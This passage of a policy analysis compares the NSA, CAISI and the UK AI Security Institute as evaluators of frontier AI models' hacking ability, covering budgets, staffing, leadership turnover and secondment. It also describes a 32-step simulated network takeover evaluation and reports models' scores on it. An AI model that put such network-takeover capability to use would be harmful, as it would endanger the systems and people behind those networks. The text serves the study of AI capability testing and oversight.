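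The House and Senate intelligence committees can see secrets that other members of Congress can't, and the law requires agencies to keep them informed. They could ask the NSA for the threshold and for every ruling it has made. They can also change the law or cut a budget, but they don't decide individual cases, so the most a company could expect from them is a sympathetic hearing.

The committees can also know about a problem and be unable to tell the public. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, warned that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but he couldn't say what the interpretation was. Two years later, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that a secret court had used it to let the NSA collect records of most Americans' phone calls. In May 2015, after hearing arguments from both sides, an ordinary appeals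 court ruled that the Act had never authorised the collection.

Congress responded the next month by requiring the government to review every significant opinion of the surveillance court for release, and to publish as much as possible or at least a summary. The government can keep targets' names secret but generally has to disclose how the court read the law. A similar duty for frontier AI would let the NSA keep its 50 test systems secret, but require it to publish what it counts as advanced hacking ability and explain in general terms why one company's model was over the threshold and a competitor's was not.

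## Who has the staff, skills and access

Even a sensible division of work fails if a body can't do its task. For example, an agency could clearly explain its finding on whether a model crossed a threshold and still be wrong, because its testers didn't know how to get the best performance out of the model.

People who want the NSA in charge tend to think the necessary expertise cannot be moved out of the security agencies, where hackers learn on the job with secret tools. Those who prefer a civilian body think it could hire people who understand AI models and get access to the agencies' secrets. The American and British testing centres are useful evidence on this question because both belong to civilian departments.

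### CAISI's work and budget

By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

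Specialists from other departments comment on CAISI's evaluations, and can take part in them, through TRAINS, the interagency task force CAISI set up in 2024. Because the agreements also cover classified testing, CAISI, a civilian office, can use classified information to test a company's model. NIST didn't say how many of the 40 evaluations were classified.

The number of evaluations also doesn't show how thorough they were. The think tank IFP points out that a model's score depends on the software tools around it, so testers have to try many combinations to find out what it can do. They then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's working, since the model may have guessed an answer or failed only because the question was faulty. A tester who skips these steps could easily pass a dangerous model.

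The technical staff this work needs are expensive. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a government technology fund raises the total to about $15 million. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at roughly $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30, with nothing left for computing.

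IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. The President requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. The House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs about $100 million. These figures depend on how much testing each party wants, but they all imply that the present budget is too small.

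Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte's committee that good testers can easily earn more in the private sector. CAISI has still recruited some of them. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (making models do what people intend). Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

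### Changes at the top

CAISI has had more trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days in April. The White House had him removed after realising where he used to work, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A department official indicated that Fall's appointment had always been temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

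Burns's removal points to a problem any government will have. Only a few companies build frontier models, so most people with experience of building them have worked for a company the government wants to test. They may have friends or shares there. Requiring them to sell the shares and stay out of decisions about their old employer would solve much of the problem, while a ban on hiring them would leave few qualified candidates.

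CAISI's place in the government has also become less clear. In November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISI. In October CNA had relayed an account that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier. A White House official said CAISI's leaders needed to be moved closer to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

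Critics worry that officials will alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Its old position didn't give it much influence. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department restricted the model in June, but that the tests had little effect on the decision. Still, a political adviser who sees a result first can ask for changes, and outsiders would struggle to notice them now that CAISI has stopped publishing its reports.

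### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, the institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 advanced models, and has access agreements with the major developers. We can't compare the 30 models directly with CAISI's 40 evaluations, since CAISI may have evaluated the same model several times.

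The difference in funding is clearer. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer, which counts the loan, says the institute has almost six times as much. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. The British government promised another £120 million in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The pledge came two days after governments and companies took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

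The AI Security Institute also has close ties to the intelligence world. It has an interim director from GCHQ and policy and operations staff from the national security community, and it works with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Security Matters describes a joint research laboratory that has an initial £8.22 million in government funding and includes the institute, GCHQ, the NCSC and several universities as partners.

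Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about skill, because CAISI may have reported its findings privately. But the developers evidently found the British testers' work useful, even though the testers were foreign and had no power over the companies.

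### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The institute's cyber evaluations give a better idea of what a civilian body can measure. In one, The Last Ones, an AI model has to take over a simulated corporate network. The institute divides the attack into 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In a multi-stage hacking test, the model has to use what it finds at one stage to reach the next, whereas many short tests only require it to find a single flaw. It might, for example, find a password on a forgotten computer, use it to log in to a second machine, and discover there how to reach a previously closed part of the network. If it loses track of the password or gives up on a promising route, it gets stuck. Testers can count how many steps it completed, which is more informative than a pass or fail result.

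In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed all 32 before. Mythos averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

Three successes in 10 attempts are statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so some of the apparent improvement in May could be luck. The simulated network also had no security staff trying to stop the intruder, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that Mythos could take over a weakly defended network, but they do not establish whether it could take over a better defended one, such as a bank's.

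Even so, a civilian evaluator measured much the same ability that the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is meant to measure, and it published the scores without giving attackers a method they could copy. This shows that the testers don't have to work for an intelligence agency. It doesn't prove that a civilian body could do this without help, because the institute may have relied on GCHQ's knowledge to design the attack.

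### CISA's losses and the NSA's new structure

CISA helps build the American benchmark, but it has lost many of the people it would need. The Trump administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a critic of the administration. The White House has also proposed cutting the agency's budget by another $700 million, though Congress may reject the proposal. Much of the damage had already happened by June, when the President gave CISA new work on AI.

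CISA also lacked access to the models. IFP found that the agency still couldn't use Mythos weeks after its release. Security agencies, like civilian departments, don't automatically have the tools or staff to deal with frontier AI.

The NSA has largely escaped such cuts, although the Brennan Center says the agency went through a politically motivated purge of its leadership in 2025. The NSA is now reorganising into new mission centres, including one for AI. The change was due to start in October and finish in January 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz (2026), which relies on a Nextgov/FCW report with an unnamed source. The NSA's cybersecurity chief, David Imbordino, has described how AI could help analysts sort through large volumes of information, but this plan for using AI is little evidence of how well the agency can test it.

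The NSA almost certainly has far more expert hackers than CAISI, but it hasn't published how many people it has testing AI models, which models they have tested or what they found. Outsiders therefore can't compare it with either civilian evaluator, or tell whether its testers could get a better result from Mythos than the British institute did. Anyone who calls the NSA the best tester is relying on its reputation in other kinds of hacking.

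The government could privately compare the NSA and CAISI by giving both the same unreleased model and the same simulated network, then having someone with a clearance assess how far each team got and which dangers it missed.

### What one body can lend another

"Expertise" covers several things, and an agency may have some without the others. A highly skilled tester may lack a security clearance, and an intelligence officer who has one may never have inspected a company.

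| Kind of capacity | Who has it now | Can they lend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill in testing models | UK institute, CAISI, AI companies, probably the NSA | Yes, by sending people, but there are few of them |
| Security clearances | Security agencies, the Energy Department's laboratories | People can move, but their agency controls which secrets they may share |
| Access to unreleased models | CAISI and the UK institute, and for some models the NSA and Energy Department | Only if the developer agrees |
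| Experience of inspection and enforcement | Bank, nuclear and communications regulators, the FTC | People can move, but their legal powers stay behind |

Secondment, or temporarily lending an employee to another organisation, works best for bringing in technical skill. IFP notes that partner agencies can lend CAISI staff without charge, and that a law on personnel exchanges lets the federal government borrow people from places such as universities. CAISI also invites guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Kratsios wants experts to come for "tours of duty". A tester on a two-year tour would bring recent knowledge of how companies train models, which a permanent official gradually loses.

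IFP considers these loans too small and piecemeal to support even a minimal CAISI. The lending agency can also recall its staff. If the NSA lends ten hackers to a civilian evaluator and then faces a crisis abroad, it will want them back, and the evaluator may have to stop testing halfway through. The evaluator also needs some permanent staff who can judge the borrowed staff's work, or it will end up trusting the NSA as NIST did with Dual_EC.

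A civilian agency doesn't gain access to secrets just by borrowing someone with a clearance. Suppose an NSA analyst joins CAISI and knows that Chinese hackers already use the method a model has just discovered. She may tell only colleagues who have the right clearance and a need to know, and only in a secure room. CAISI therefore needs its own cleared staff and classified computers. It can build these up over time, but the NSA would still decide what to share.

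CAISI's access to models depends on developers' trust, because its agreements with them are voluntary. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department. A move to the Department of War might help with clearances but reduce CAISI's access to models, particularly those from Anthropic, which is still fighting that department in court. If Congress required developers to submit their models, access would depend less on their relations with CAISI's parent department.

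### Are auditors scarcer than hackers?

An inspector who visits a frontier developer needs technical skill, but also has to choose which records to demand, notice when a manager's answer doesn't match the logs, and write up a finding that will survive an appeal.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people in the NSA can do this, but security agencies do have some auditors. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Department of War, inspects thousands of private sites that handle classified information. It checks them against a published federal rule, and a contractor that fails badly can lose its clearance and the classified work that depends on it. But those contractors chose to do classified work for the government, and an AI company that sells to the public may not have. The TSA's oversight of pipelines is a closer parallel, though its first technical rules worked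 badly.

Many civilian regulators have experienced investigators but few people who could test a frontier model or break into a well-defended network. British reviews found that infrastructure regulators needed stronger skills even though they could ask the NCSC for advice. A new American regulator would compete for the same small group of experts as CAISI, which can't yet afford many of them.

Auditors are probably easier to find than people who can test frontier models. Accounting firms and bank regulators have trained them for decades, and an intelligence agency could hire some. It would have more trouble building the system auditors need, which includes published procedures, lawyers who know what evidence a court will accept, and managers who reward careful findings as much as useful secrets. Jay Clayton knows such a system from running the SEC, but he couldn't bring the system itself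 with him when he became Director of National Intelligence.

It is easier to add testers to a regulator than to turn an intelligence agency into a regulator. A regulator with legal authority and some technical staff could put ten borrowed NSA hackers to work within months, provided they had a model to test. The NSA could borrow ten SEC inspectors just as quickly, but they couldn't demand an AI company's records or fine it until Congress gave the NSA those powers.
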